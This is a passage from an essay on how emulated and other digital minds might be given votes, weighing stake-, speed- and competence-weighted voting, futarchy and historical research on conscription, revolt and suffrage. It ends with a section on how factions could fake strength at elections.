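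This seems to conflict with the Rae-Taylor theorem, under which simple majority rule gives each individual the best chance of getting their way. In a paper in Bowman's collection, Katharina Berndt Rasmussen argues that the results about what is best for individuals and for the group only seem contradictory. A small example suggests how individuals can gain from unequal weights. Three voters make many decisions, and each is equally likely to favour either option. In each decision, one randomly chosen voter has a stake of 10 and the others have stakes of 1. Under equal votes, everyone gets their way three times out of four, which is worth an average of 3 per decision to each voter. If votes are weighted by stake, the voter with a stake of 10 always wins and the others get their way half the time. Each voter wins less often, but the average rises to 3.67 because they always win when their stake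 is 10.

That average depends on the large stakes going to different people at different times. If one voter always has the stake of 10, the other two do worse under the weighted rule, and later decisions don't make up for it. Speed-weighted voting has this problem because an em's speed would usually stay about the same across decisions.

Stakes could also determine who votes at all. Many theorists think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, another contributor to Bowman's volume, notes that the political scientist Robert Dahl called this probably the best general principle of inclusion but was troubled by its implications. A Latin American friend had suggested to Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. Weighting votes by stake makes this conclusion less alarming, since foreigners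 with small stakes would get small votes. An em city whose cooling system heated a neighbouring city's water might have to give each resident there a tenth of a vote on cooling and none on schools.

Including future people in the vote would change far more. Gustaf Arrhenius proposes in the same volume that "guardian angels" might vote for people who don't exist yet. He finds that, with these votes included, some versions of the principle that everyone affected should have a say lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. In an em city, guardians for the trillions of copies that might exist next year could outvote everyone alive today.

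### Minds with more at stake than any human

The hardest cases for the principle are digital minds that are not copies of human brains. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources, and "super-patient" for one with superhuman moral status. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a similar being, a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

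Shulman and Bostrom suggest how such a mind might be possible. Humans evolved to feel intense pain because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing. No single meal can improve those chances by as much, so selection for equally intense pleasure was weaker. An engineer would not have to keep this imbalance, and could perhaps design a mind whose pleasures were at least as strong as the worst human suffering.

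Suppose a mind of this kind lived in a town of 100,000 humans and had a million times a human's stake in every decision. If votes were weighted by stake, it would have 91 per cent of the votes. A consistent supporter of proportional influence could accept this, on the grounds that the mind would lose more from being outvoted than everyone else in the town put together. But the townspeople would live under a ruler they could never remove. They could give the mind's interests great weight without giving it control, for example by appointing a court to protect those interests. The same distinction matters for beings that cannot use a vote. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue in Bowman's volume that AIs would have to meet standards of patiency (roughly, having interests of their own) and agency before they could take part in democratic decisions.

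If votes were weighted by stake, anyone who designed minds could also design their stakes. A faction could create a mind that would suffer terribly if taxes rose, then claim a million votes against taxes on its behalf. This would have the same effect as manufacturing voters by copying, but would take only one mind. Shulman and Bostrom also describe minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. These minds might be content but would have almost no stake in an election, so the rule would reward designers for making minds that were hard to satisfy.

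Officials would struggle to check claims that one voter cares more about an issue than another. In standard decision theory, a utility function represents what an agent prefers and how much risk it would take to get it. Multiplying every number in the function by a thousand changes none of the agent's choices. Its behaviour can therefore show that it cares more about taxes than about parks, but not that it cares more about taxes than its neighbour does. Such comparisons are easier for ems than for other digital minds because ems have human brains with few changes, so an hour of life probably matters about as much to one em as to another.

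Posner and Weyl favour quadratic voting, in which people reveal their stakes by paying for votes. The price is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, someone who cares ten times as much about a result should buy about ten times as many votes, if everyone is equally rich. But ten copies could buy one vote each for a total of 10, while a single em would pay 100 for ten votes. To prevent this, the city would have to charge each clan as a single buyer, which means deciding again which copies belong together.

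### Plural voting and epistocracy

Someone with a lot at stake may still vote for the wrong thing. Econlib quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that as the number of voters grows, each vote matters less and the voter has less incentive to use it carefully. This would be a serious problem in an electorate of trillions, except for clans large enough to change the result. Hanson suggests that ems might use random juries of voters. Each of a hundred jurors would have a much better reason to study the question, although the city would have to make sure they did not all come from one clan.

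John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people with better judgement should have extra votes, and he took their occupation or education as rough evidence of it. He still wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, because rulers easily overlook the interests of people who have none. He objected to giving extra votes for property alone, and thought poor people should be able to earn them by passing an examination. He also thought educated people must not have so many votes that they could pass laws in their own interest against everyone else's. British graduates had a second vote, for special university seats, until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

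Jason Brennan is the best-known recent supporter of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. According to Illing's *Epistocracy* (2018), Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* that democracy is not necessarily more just than other systems, and does not empower citizens or make outcomes more equitable. Brennan objects to treating the vote as a symbol and compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence, and he thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under decisions that other people made ignorantly or carelessly.

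He has suggested several alternatives to equal votes. In one, everyone still votes, but they also answer factual questions about politics and give their age, income and other personal details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had known the answers. This is meant to correct for some groups knowing less than others.

David Estlund's main objection is that knowing better does not give someone the right to command. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it. Estlund also argues that the people who qualify for extra votes may share unidentified biases, so their decisions could be worse even if each of them knows more. Brennan can reply to the first objection that equal votes also give people power over others who never agreed to it. This reply does not address the hidden biases. Statistical correction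 does not address them either, because statisticians can correct only for differences they have thought to measure.

Among ems, these biases could be extreme because everyone who qualified might come from one clan. Hanson points out that a clan can train one member and then copy it, so each copy's training costs very little. If that member passed the examination, a million copies made afterwards could pass it too. Hanson also expects favouritism within clans to make professional experts less reliable. Examiners would belong to clans too, and might write questions that their own copies found easy.

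### How much a good judge's vote should count

A result from probability theory gives the best voting weights for a simple case. Two options are equally likely to be the better one, and choosing wrongly is equally bad either way. All voters want the better option, and they make mistakes independently.

Suppose a voter who is right with probability *p* votes for option A. She would do this with probability *p* if A were better and 1 − *p* if B were better. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by *p*/(1 − *p*). If several independent voters choose A, their figures multiply together. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each voter's best weight is:

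log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Chance of being right | Odds of being right | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

A voter who is right half the time should have no weight, and one who is usually wrong should have negative weight, since their vote is evidence for the other option. A voter with *p* = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the total of 2.03 for five voters with *p* = 0.6. If all five disagree with her, she is still slightly more likely to be right. If a sixth such voter joined them, their total would rise to 2.43 and they would be more likely to be right.

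Weighting votes can make a large difference in a small group. If these six voters each had one vote and settled ties with a coin toss, they would be right about 77 per cent of the time. With the best weights, the expert decides alone, and the group is right 90 per cent of the time.

Mill's scale was quite close to this formula. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. If the labourer were right 60 per cent of the time, the professional would need to be right about 88 to 92 per cent of the time to deserve that many. Nobody has shown that lawyers judge political questions so well. To measure *p*, officials would need many past decisions on which everyone agreed about the right answer, and political disputes rarely end in such agreement. Many are also about whose interests should come first, so they may have no answer that is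 right for everyone.

### Why a thousand copies know little more than one

The formula fails when voters make the same mistakes, as fresh copies do. If officials treated a thousand copies of an em with *p* = 0.6 as independent, they would give the copies a total weight of 405 and regard the copies' choice as almost certainly better. The copies should have a total weight of 0.41, or about 0.0004 each, so a single opponent with *p* = 0.9 should outvote all of them.

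Even a few copies that think independently can be valuable, though an ordinary vote may lose the benefit. Suppose 900 of the copies keep their source's opinion, while 100 examine the question again and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of the thousand will still follow the source and be right only 60 per cent of the time, whereas a majority of the 100 alone would be right about 98 per cent of the time. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because copies of one brain would probably share many blind spots even after thinking again, but it would be larger if they had worked in different jobs and learned different things. Arrhenius and the mathematician Klas Markström, in Bowman's volume, develop a framework that includes the benefits a group can get from differences among its members.

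How a government counts copies can therefore matter more than how it ranks experts. Suppose 300 clans each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. If each clan has one vote, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and extra votes for experts could hardly improve on that. If each copy has one vote and a single clan has more than half the copies, that clan always wins, and the result is right only 60 per cent of the time.

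### Weighing opinions by the money behind them

Hanson's decision markets would weigh opinions without anyone having to test voters or compare copies. He calls a government that relies on them a futarchy. Citizens vote on the government's goals, and traders bet on which policies would achieve them.

For example, suppose a city elects representatives who define a welfare index from 0 to 100, and someone proposes a new power station. Traders can buy an asset that will pay, in five years, one credit for every point on the index. They trade it in two markets, one that applies if the city builds the power station and one that applies if it does not. If the price is 62 in the first market and 58 in the second, the city builds it. The organisers then cancel all trades in the second market and return the money.

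A trader who thinks the index would be only 55 with the power station can sell the asset at 62, which pushes the price down. If he is right, he makes 7 credits on each one he sells. If he is wrong, he loses money and has less to bet next time. Identical copies do not gain influence by agreeing, because a thousand copies with one credit each can bet no more than one em with a thousand credits. They also have a reason to look for information that others have missed, since they cannot profit from what the price already reflects.

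Rich traders have more influence in these markets, as they would under speed-weighted voting, but they risk losing their money if they use it badly. That risk deters them less when they would gain from the policy itself. A clan that expected 1,000 credits from contracts for the power station might willingly lose 100 by pushing up the price. Other traders could profit by betting against the clan, but only if they recognised the manipulation and had enough money. Greenberg (2023), in *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)*, discusses how people might game a futarchy. Fast ems would also have an advantage, because a kilo-em could study the news for over 16 subjective hours in each calendar minute and trade before slower ems had finished reading it.

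The prices can mislead even when everyone is honest. If the city was likely to build the power station only when the economy was doing well, traders would expect a higher index with the station than without it, even if the station had no effect on the economy. The city would then wrongly conclude that building the station would raise the index.

Most importantly, traders cannot decide what the index should measure. If it measures average income per em, the city may score well while deleting the poor. The city would still need to decide how many votes each em gets in choosing the measure. Hanson thinks competitive clans and cities might commit to markets that promote profit or long-term influence, which would settle the question in favour of whoever owned the clan or ran the city.

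### Which minds each measure favours

In the city of 700 retired ems, 250 office workers and 50 guards, suppose someone proposes switching off the retired ems' computers and sharing the savings among everyone else.

| Group | Votes by speed | Stake in the decision | What they are likely to know | Fighting strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 retired ems | 0.7 | The rest of their lives | What the city would destroy | None |
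| 250 office workers | 250,000 | A share of the savings | How much the city would save | Little |
| 50 guards | 50 | A share of the savings | Whether anyone would resist | All the weapons |

Weighting votes by speed would let the workers have the retired ems switched off, while weighting them by stake would let the retired ems prevent this. If votes were weighted by fighting strength, the guards would decide. Weighting by competence gives no clear answer, because each group knows something the others do not.

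The measures would agree more often in a city where fast ems also controlled the weapons. If those weapons worked at computer speed, slow soldiers would be of little use, and fast ems would have most of the strength as well as most of the votes by speed. They would also have more time to study each proposal and would experience far more time in each term. Such a city might manage well for years without deciding which measure it was using. It would have to decide if a proposal threatened slow ems' lives, or if its soldiers had to work with heavy machines that no em could speed up.

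Competence would differ from the other measures because making copies does not increase it. A clan that made a million identical copies would have a million times the speed-weighted votes, a million lives at stake and perhaps a million soldiers, but its vote would be no more likely to be right.

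## Whether real elections have tracked power

The case for giving more votes to the stronger rests partly on the historical claim that people have accepted elections because votes matched fighting strength. If so, countries should have extended the vote when ordinary people became more useful or more dangerous as fighters, and elections should have kept the peace best where votes matched strength most closely. Researchers have tested parts of this claim with two centuries of data on armies, revolts and voting rights. Their measures are indirect because nobody recorded how many fighters each party's voters could have supplied.

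### Mass armies and the vote

For most of history, no state could have made soldiers of all its men, because armies lived off the land they marched across and an army of millions would soon have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit. They compared 443 country-years of war (one country at war for one year) among 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, allowing for fixed differences between countries. After 1859, when France first made heavy use of railways in a war, the average share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. The eighteenth-century average had been 1.6 per cent. After 1970, around the time that cruise missiles became practical, the share fell by 2.0 points. It did not change detectably after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing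 the citizen army.

The evidence about railways is better than the evidence about missiles. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Governments that expected a war tended to nationalise their railways rather than build more, so the track probably helped to create the armies rather than the reverse. The effect of cruise missiles is harder to judge because great powers fought few wars after 1970, and those that acquired the missiles were changing in many other ways. The study also explains only the size of armies, not who could vote.

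*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers a theory that connects conscription to the vote. A ruling elite that relies on conscripts needs them to fight hard, but cannot easily check whether each one does. It could promise them a share of the country's income after the war, but the soldiers will believe this only if they can threaten to refuse to fight the next time. Once a long peace makes the next war seem remote, that threat weakens and the elite is tempted to stop paying. Giving the soldiers the vote solves this, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

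The theory predicts that elites will share power only when the danger from abroad is moderate. If the elite would lose little in a defeat, it concedes nothing. If defeat would be ruinous, soldiers will trust the elite's promise of money because it badly needs them to fight, so it can keep political power. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, which had no natural borders, abolished serfdom in 1807 and why Germany introduced sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions in the 1880s while the elite stayed in control. Britain and the United States were harder to invade, and extended the vote instead. The British electorate grew from 8 million to 21 million at the end of the First World War.

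Ticchi and Vindigni support the theory with case histories but no statistical test. The theory is also hard to refute, because a historian who knows what an elite conceded can always label the danger low, moderate or extreme to fit. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without fighting a war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute these reforms to fear of revolution and rivalry within the elite. Germany became a democracy in 1919 after losing a war and while facing a serious threat of revolution, so either could have been enough to cause the change.

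*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests two explanations for why conscription might lead to votes. The first is a bargain in which men serve in return for the vote, so a government should extend the vote to men during a war, when it asks the most of them. The second is a threat, because a government fears the armed men it has brought together. This fear should lead to democratic reforms of every kind just after a war, when the soldiers come home and the danger is greatest.

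They combined records of conscription, wars and voting rights from 1817 onwards, leaving out countries where all men could already vote. That left 1,371 country-years, in which governments extended the vote to more classes of men 47 times. After controlling for income, economic growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals, they estimated the chance of an extension in any one year:

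| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If these chances stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote, compared with 6 per cent for a country without it. Conscription had no detectable effect in peacetime. It also did not make a country more likely to change from autocracy to democracy, even after a war, which counts against the idea that rulers gave in to a threat from their own soldiers.

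The weakest point is the small number of extensions, since a few large wars could have produced much of the pattern. The main analysis also counts an extension in the year after a war ended as a wartime one, which makes it harder to tell the bargain explanation from the threat explanation. Ingesson and colleagues repeated the analysis without this delay and got much the same result.

Whether Germany is an example of the bargain depends on what counts as having a vote. Ingesson and colleagues treat Bismarck's extension of the vote to all men in 1871 as a clear example. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that the German elite avoided the bargain, because real power lay with an upper chamber that Prussia controlled, and Prussia's own voting system favoured the rich. The Prussian system is one of the closest historical precedents for power-weighted voting. It divided voters into three classes by the tax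 they paid and gave each class equal influence, so a few rich men could have as much influence as many poor ones. In 1917, when the government badly needed the poor to keep fighting, the Kaiser promised to abolish the system after the war, which suggests that wealth was a poor measure of power in a war of mass armies.

Voting rights did not shrink along with armies, as they should have if they simply followed military usefulness. After 1970, great powers at war mobilised about as small a share of their people as they had before 1859. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States ended it in 1973, but neither took votes away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam, and did not raise it again after the draft ended. Ticchi and Vindigni's model is consistent with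 this because it assumes that democracy is permanent once an elite has conceded it. A supporter of power-weighted voting still needs to explain why a strong minority does not take votes back.

### Fear of revolt

Civilians can also threaten a government. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolutions. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) develops a version of this theory for two neighbouring countries, in which nobody is sure whether the moment is right for a revolt.

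Suppose a successful revolution would be worth 4 a year to each rebel, and everyone values next year at nine-tenths of this year. The gains are then worth 40 in total. Revolting costs each rebel 8, and succeeds half the time if the moment is right but never otherwise. People will revolt if they think the chance that the moment is right is above 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8. If they normally put the chance at 0.3, the elite is safe, but if a report of unrest raises their estimate to 0.6, the elite must act or risk a revolution. Suppose sharing power would cost each member of the elite 3 a year, or 30 in total. The elite will extend the vote if repression would cost each member more than 30, and repress if it would cost less.

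News of a revolt also affects neighbouring countries where conditions are similar, because people there infer that the rebels had some reason to think the moment was right. In this example, even if the revolt failed, the neighbours would put the chance at about 0.43, which is still high enough to make them revolt. Aidt and Jensen therefore use revolutionary events abroad to measure how threatened an elite felt at home.

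Aidt and Jensen's data cover European countries from 1820 to 1938. Each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform of voting rights. Such an increase in the odds would raise a yearly chance of 4 per cent to nearly 7 per cent. Countries that were about to reform anyway might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences of this kind would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as everything they measured, including income, education, trade and war, to explain the whole result.

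This makes coincidence unlikely but does not prove that fear was the reason. A revolution in Paris could frighten a minister in another capital, but it could also persuade him that reform was right or show his opponents how to organise. The study measures neither the elite's beliefs nor the rebels' actual strength.

Aidt and Jensen's finding also does not conflict with that of Ingesson and colleagues, who found no effect of returning soldiers on whether countries became democracies. Aidt and Jensen studied voting rights instead, and the people most likely to revolt in nineteenth-century Europe may not have been former conscripts.

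Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't support continually adjusting votes to strength. A government that feared an uprising could cut taxes or hand out bread, but people would expect this help to end when the danger passed. The vote was worth more to them because they would keep it when they were no longer dangerous. A constitution that reduced a group's votes as soon as the group became weaker would remove that advantage. On this account, giving poor people the vote was meant to leave them with more votes than their current strength would justify, and it usually has.

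### When votes and strength matched

Colombia is a rare test of whether elections keep the peace when votes do follow fighting strength. Most Colombians identified strongly with either the Liberals or the Conservatives, and both parties could raise militias from their supporters, so a party with more voters in a town was likely to have more fighters there too. Yet from the mid-1940s to the early 1960s, the two parties fought a civil conflict known as La Violencia, which killed 100,000 to 200,000 people.

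Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, compared Colombian municipalities between 1946 and 1950. Fighting was more intense where the parties had similar support than where one party dominated. Many political scientists would expect the opposite if, as Przeworski argues, the hope of winning later keeps losers from rebelling.

Chacón and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a party with a good chance of winning an election may also have a good chance of winning a war. Close elections also leave politicians with less. In their model, parties compete by promising voters some of the government's income, and the closer the race, the more the two of them give away. Suppose holding office is worth 100 and a party with a 50 per cent chance of winning promises half of this to voters. It would keep 50 if it won, so its expected gain is 25. With the same kind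 of electorate, a party with an 80 per cent chance would keep 80 if it won, for an expected gain of 64, while its rival would keep 20, for an expected gain of 4.

To compare this with fighting, suppose that each party has the same chance of winning a war as of winning the election, that the winner of a war keeps the whole 100, and that each side loses 20 by fighting:

| Chances of winning | Expected from an election | Expected from a war | Better for both |
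|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 | 30 and 30 | War |
| 60% and 40% | 36 and 16 | 40 and 20 | War |
| 80% and 20% | 64 and 4 | 60 and 0 | Election |

Votes match strength perfectly in every row, but only the most unequal pair of parties chooses an election. If each side would lose more than 25 by fighting, both would prefer elections at any balance of support. In the paper's fuller model, the stronger party starts the fighting, even though it might well have won an election.

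Chacón and colleagues also compare two former British colonies. In Mauritius, people of East Indian descent were about 70 per cent of the population, and the country stayed democratic. In Guyana they were about 50 per cent, and the leader of the rival party made himself a dictator. The researchers turned to the Colombian data because, as they acknowledge, two countries can differ for many reasons.

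Those data have limits too. They show a correlation between towns within one war, and a town that one party dominated might have been quiet because its opponents had fled or were afraid to resist. Militias were also fighting over a country, so the national balance may have mattered more to them than the balance in one town. The finding is also in tension with Przeworski's finding that democracies are more likely to fall when one party controls over two-thirds of the legislature. Both could be true, since dominating a town is different from dominating a country, but together they give no reason to think that matching votes to strength is enough to keep peace.

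### Voters who could not fight

Armies have conscripted very few women, so Ingesson and colleagues used women's suffrage as a check on their main result. If conscription had been linked to women's suffrage, some other cause would probably have explained both. They found no such link, which makes their account of male suffrage more believable. It also means that the bargain with conscripts cannot explain how women, who are about half of the voters in modern democracies, got the vote.

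Ticchi and Vindigni reply that women earned the vote by doing the work of men who had gone to the front. President Woodrow Wilson told the United States Senate in 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war, and some suffragists threatened to do less war work if they did not get the vote. In 1917 Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21.

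But Ticchi and Vindigni's own dates for universal suffrage do not fit this explanation well:

| Country | Position in the First World War | Universal suffrage |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Neutral | 1915 |
| Norway | Neutral | 1915 |
| Sweden | Neutral | 1918 |
| Netherlands | Neutral | 1919 |
| Austria | Defeated | 1918 |
| Germany | Defeated | 1919 |
| France | On the winning side | 1946 |
| Italy | On the winning side | 1946 |
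| Belgium | On the winning side | 1948 |

Other historians date the change in Norway and France two years earlier, which does not affect the comparison. Women in the neutral countries got the vote as early as any, though they had not replaced men sent to the front. France conscripted about a fifth of its population but did not give women the vote until the next world war. Fear of revolution might explain the reforms in the defeated countries, and perhaps those in Sweden and the Netherlands, since they followed the Russian Revolution of 1917, but Denmark and Norway acted before it. Britain gave women the vote in 1918 only if they were over 30 and met a property test, which excluded many younger women who had worked in the factories.

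The power account also has difficulty explaining why democracies let people keep voting after they are too old to be drafted. A defender could say that old people once served, have money, or have children who would fight for them. Any of these might be true, but if all of them count, the theory can explain giving the vote to almost anyone.

The history of Black voters in the United States gives the power account more support. Many Black men had fought for the Union in the Civil War, and supporters of the Fifteenth Amendment argued that they had earned the vote. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". After the federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters, Southern states denied most Black citizens the vote for decades. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down one of the most effective methods of doing this, primary elections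 open only to white voters. A New York Times reporter thought the shared sacrifices of the Second World War were the real reason for the ruling. So Black Americans won the vote partly by fighting and lost it when nobody stronger was willing to defend it. A court later helped to restore it, although they could not have taken it back by force.

The largest exception comes from soldiers' obedience to their officers. If elected governments survived because the voters could outfight anyone who attacked them, conscription should protect democracy, since a conscript army consists of voters. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscription were no less likely to suffer a coup than those without it. Their records of conscription are rough, and coups against democracies are rare, so they could have missed a modest effect. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments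 in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. When some French officers tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, conscripts refused to follow them and the attempt failed, but this seems to have been unusual. Soldiers in a working army find it hard to organise a refusal. Ingesson and colleagues think the officers' attitudes matter more than how the state recruits everyone else.

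### Other reasons why people accept elections

People may obey election results because they think they should. This would explain why armed officers give way to unarmed voters, and why countries that no longer need mass armies still let everyone vote. Beliefs about fairness could also explain some of the evidence on war. Governments found it embarrassing to force men to risk their lives while denying them the vote, and Sherman's remark was about what soldiers deserved, not what they might do if refused. But the moral case for the vote was much the same in peacetime, so beliefs about fairness alone cannot explain why conscripts were about five times as likely to gain the vote in wartime.

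Fearon's account, in which citizens use elections to judge when to resist together, fits a different part of the evidence. It could explain why voting rights outlast the emergency that produced them. It could also explain Aidt and Jensen's result, since a revolution abroad can be a signal for people waiting for others to act. The accounts would make different predictions about a country whose well-organised voters had no chance of winning a fight, but none of these studies examines such countries separately.

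A simpler explanation for why modern democracies last is that rich countries have a great deal to lose in a war, so many different voting rules might survive there. If this is right, the stability of these democracies is weak evidence that votes match strength.

Strong groups may also tolerate weak voters because they need the voters' work. A government that crushed its opponents would lose soldiers, taxpayers and factory hands. Ticchi and Vindigni's theory describes this kind of dependence, since conscripts have power because they can fight badly against a foreign enemy, not because they can defeat their own elite. Ingesson and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than they fit a threat of mutiny. Dependence would also explain why votes did not disappear after 1970, because governments that needed fewer soldiers still needed workers.

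### What carries over to ems

All of this evidence comes from humans, who are much closer to one another in fighting strength than ems would be. The studies compare countries that differed in how many people they armed, how frightened their rulers were, or how evenly parties divided the population. None includes an electorate in which one voter was as strong as a thousand others, so their estimates cannot be extended to such an electorate.

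The reasons for accepting elections would also change. The conscripts' bargain worked because a state needed millions of soldiers and could not tell who would fight hard. An em government could copy one soldier whose loyalty and skill it had already tested, so it would have no reason to offer anyone else a vote in return for service. In the city of 1,000 ems, the 700 retired ems supply no soldiers or labour, and the city could copy an office worker if it needed another. The guards and the workers would therefore lose little by ignoring the retired ems.

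Repressing ems could also be far cheaper than repressing humans. In the example based on Aidt and Jensen's model, the elite shared power only if repression would cost it more than 30. European governments had to pay police and soldiers, who might still refuse to fire on a crowd. Whoever controlled the retired ems' computers could pause all 700 at once, at almost no cost.

Norms might carry over better, because ems would begin with the habits and beliefs of the humans they came from. Someone who thought it wrong to take the vote from old people would probably still think so just after their brain was scanned. The half-century since 1970 suggests that such habits can outlast the need for mass armies, though a kilo-em would live through fifty years in less than three weeks of calendar time. The people who kept those habits also depended on workers and needed to avoid wars, and nobody has observed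 what happens to the habits when those reasons disappear.

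## False shows of strength at the ballot

If the practical reasons strong humans had for tolerating weak voters don't apply to ems, peace may depend more on each faction knowing how strong the others are. A weak faction gains by looking strong, so its rivals have to judge how easily it could have faked its voting result.

### What makes a signal believable

In signalling theory, evidence of strength is believable if a weak faction would lose more by faking it than it would gain. Suppose factions A and B contest a prize worth 100, each would lose 20 by fighting, and if they settle they split the 40 saved equally. If A knows that B would win a war half the time, B gets 50. If A knows that B would win only a fifth of the time, B gets 20. A weak B therefore gains 30 by passing for a strong one. If A mistakes a strong B for a weak one, B refuses the offer of 20 and fights, which gets it 30 on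 average. Proving its strength would get it 50 instead, a gain of 20. A signal therefore distinguishes the two if a strong B would lose less than 20 by sending it and a weak B would lose more than 30.

Speeches fail this test because they cost nothing. A parade that costs 25 for either kind of B would also fail, because a weak B would pay for it if it fooled A, while a strong B would find it too expensive.

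Human votes can be a credible sign of strength. Suppose A has 800 supporters, B has 800 if it is strong and 200 if it is weak, and getting each supporter to the polls costs 0.01. A strong B can match A's vote for 8. A weak B would spend 2 on its own supporters and need 600 more. If winning over each of them costs 0.1, the total is 62, about twice what B would gain by bluffing. People B had really won over might also fight or strike for it, in which case B would no longer be bluffing. But if a weak B could make 600 copies and run them just long enough to vote, at 0.001 each, matching A's vote would cost it only 2.6.

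### Four kinds of sham

A clan could run extra copies just to vote on election day. It could run nearly 8,800 voters for an hour each for the cost of running one soldier at the same speed for a year. Whether their votes are a sham depends on who can use the machines afterwards. A clan that owned the hardware could run soldiers on it, so its vote would be a fair guide to part of its strength. A clan that rented the hardware would have to give it back, and a rival may have rented the same machines an hour earlier. Each clan could then show a thousand extra votes using the same thousand machines, which only one of them could have in a war. If each dismissed the other's extra votes as a sham but expected to get the machines itself, both would be overconfident, and the election could make war more likely. Copies that existed only to vote also could not strike, because they would have no jobs to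 leave.

**Minds built to be loyal** are harder to classify. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a group of minds indifferent to individual casualties might have an advantage in war. If their makers kept them running and armed them, their votes could be an accurate guide to fighting strength, though not to what anyone else wanted. They would do more damage to elections of the kind Fearon describes, in which voters report whether the ruler has cheated them. Suppose a ruler cheats 600 of her 1,000 citizens, and those 600 vote against her while the rest vote for her. If she adds 300 minds that would support her whatever she did, she wins by 700 votes to 600, and her victims get no signal to resist. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a cause may not be deterred by personal punishment, so the law might have to punish their creators instead.

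**Overstating speed or hardware** helps only where speed or hardware earns votes. A registrar could time an em on a set of puzzles, but a slow em could have a faster copy take the test. Hardware is easier to count, though the same machines can be counted twice. If inspectors connected remotely to ten data centres on different days, a clan with 100 machines could redirect every connection to the same data centre and get votes for 1,000 machines.

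A faction may also want to look weak, especially if looking strong would bring taxes or inspectors. Suppose each machine that a clan declares earns a vote and owes a tax of 2 credits. If a vote is worth 3 credits to the clan in a close election and 1 in a lopsided one, the clan will declare all its machines before close elections and none before lopsided ones. Its official strength would rise and fall even though it never bought or sold a machine.

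Hidden strength can also start a war, because a rival unaware of it may demand too much. The stronger faction could reveal its weapons, but it might then owe years of unpaid tax or lose the chance of a surprise attack.

### Why rulers stage elections they would win anyway

Human rulers have long staged sham votes. Higashijima reports in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that by 2010, about nine in ten autocracies that held elections let opposition parties take part. Many of these elections were far from honest, and some rulers cheated even when they were sure to win.

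Simpser (2013), in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, argues that a rigged landslide makes a ruler look strong. This influences officials, unions, businesspeople and rival politicians as well as voters, and discourages later challenges. The abstract of his earlier paper, which appears in The Dish's *Rigging The Vote* (2010), adds that manipulation can affect whether people take part in politics by changing their expectations. For example, an opposition that expects to lose by 60 points may not bother to campaign.

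People who know that a ruler cheats can allow for it. In the model in *Elections, Fraud, and Election Monitoring in the Shadow of Revolution* (Little 2012), citizens expect fraud and discount the result accordingly, so a revolution is as likely as it would have been without fraud. The ruler still has to cheat. Little (2015) argues in *Fraud and Monitoring in Non-competitive Elections* that a ruler who did not commit fraud would look weak, because the audience expects it.

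Suppose 55 per cent of voters support a ruler and everyone expects her to add 20 points. She announces 75 per cent, and people subtract 20 and correctly conclude that she has 55. If she announced the true figure, they would still subtract 20 and think she had only 35. She therefore spends resources on fraud even though it deceives nobody.

This also explains why a ruler might invite observers and then cheat anyway. Suppose each point of apparent support is worth 1 to her, and she loses *f*²/40 by adding *f* points through fraud. She adds points until *f* reaches 20, for a total loss of 10. If observers make the loss from any given amount of fraud four times as large, she stops at 5 points and loses 2.5. Once people know about the observers, they subtract 5 from her announced 60 per cent and estimate her support at 55, the same as before, but she loses 7.5 less.

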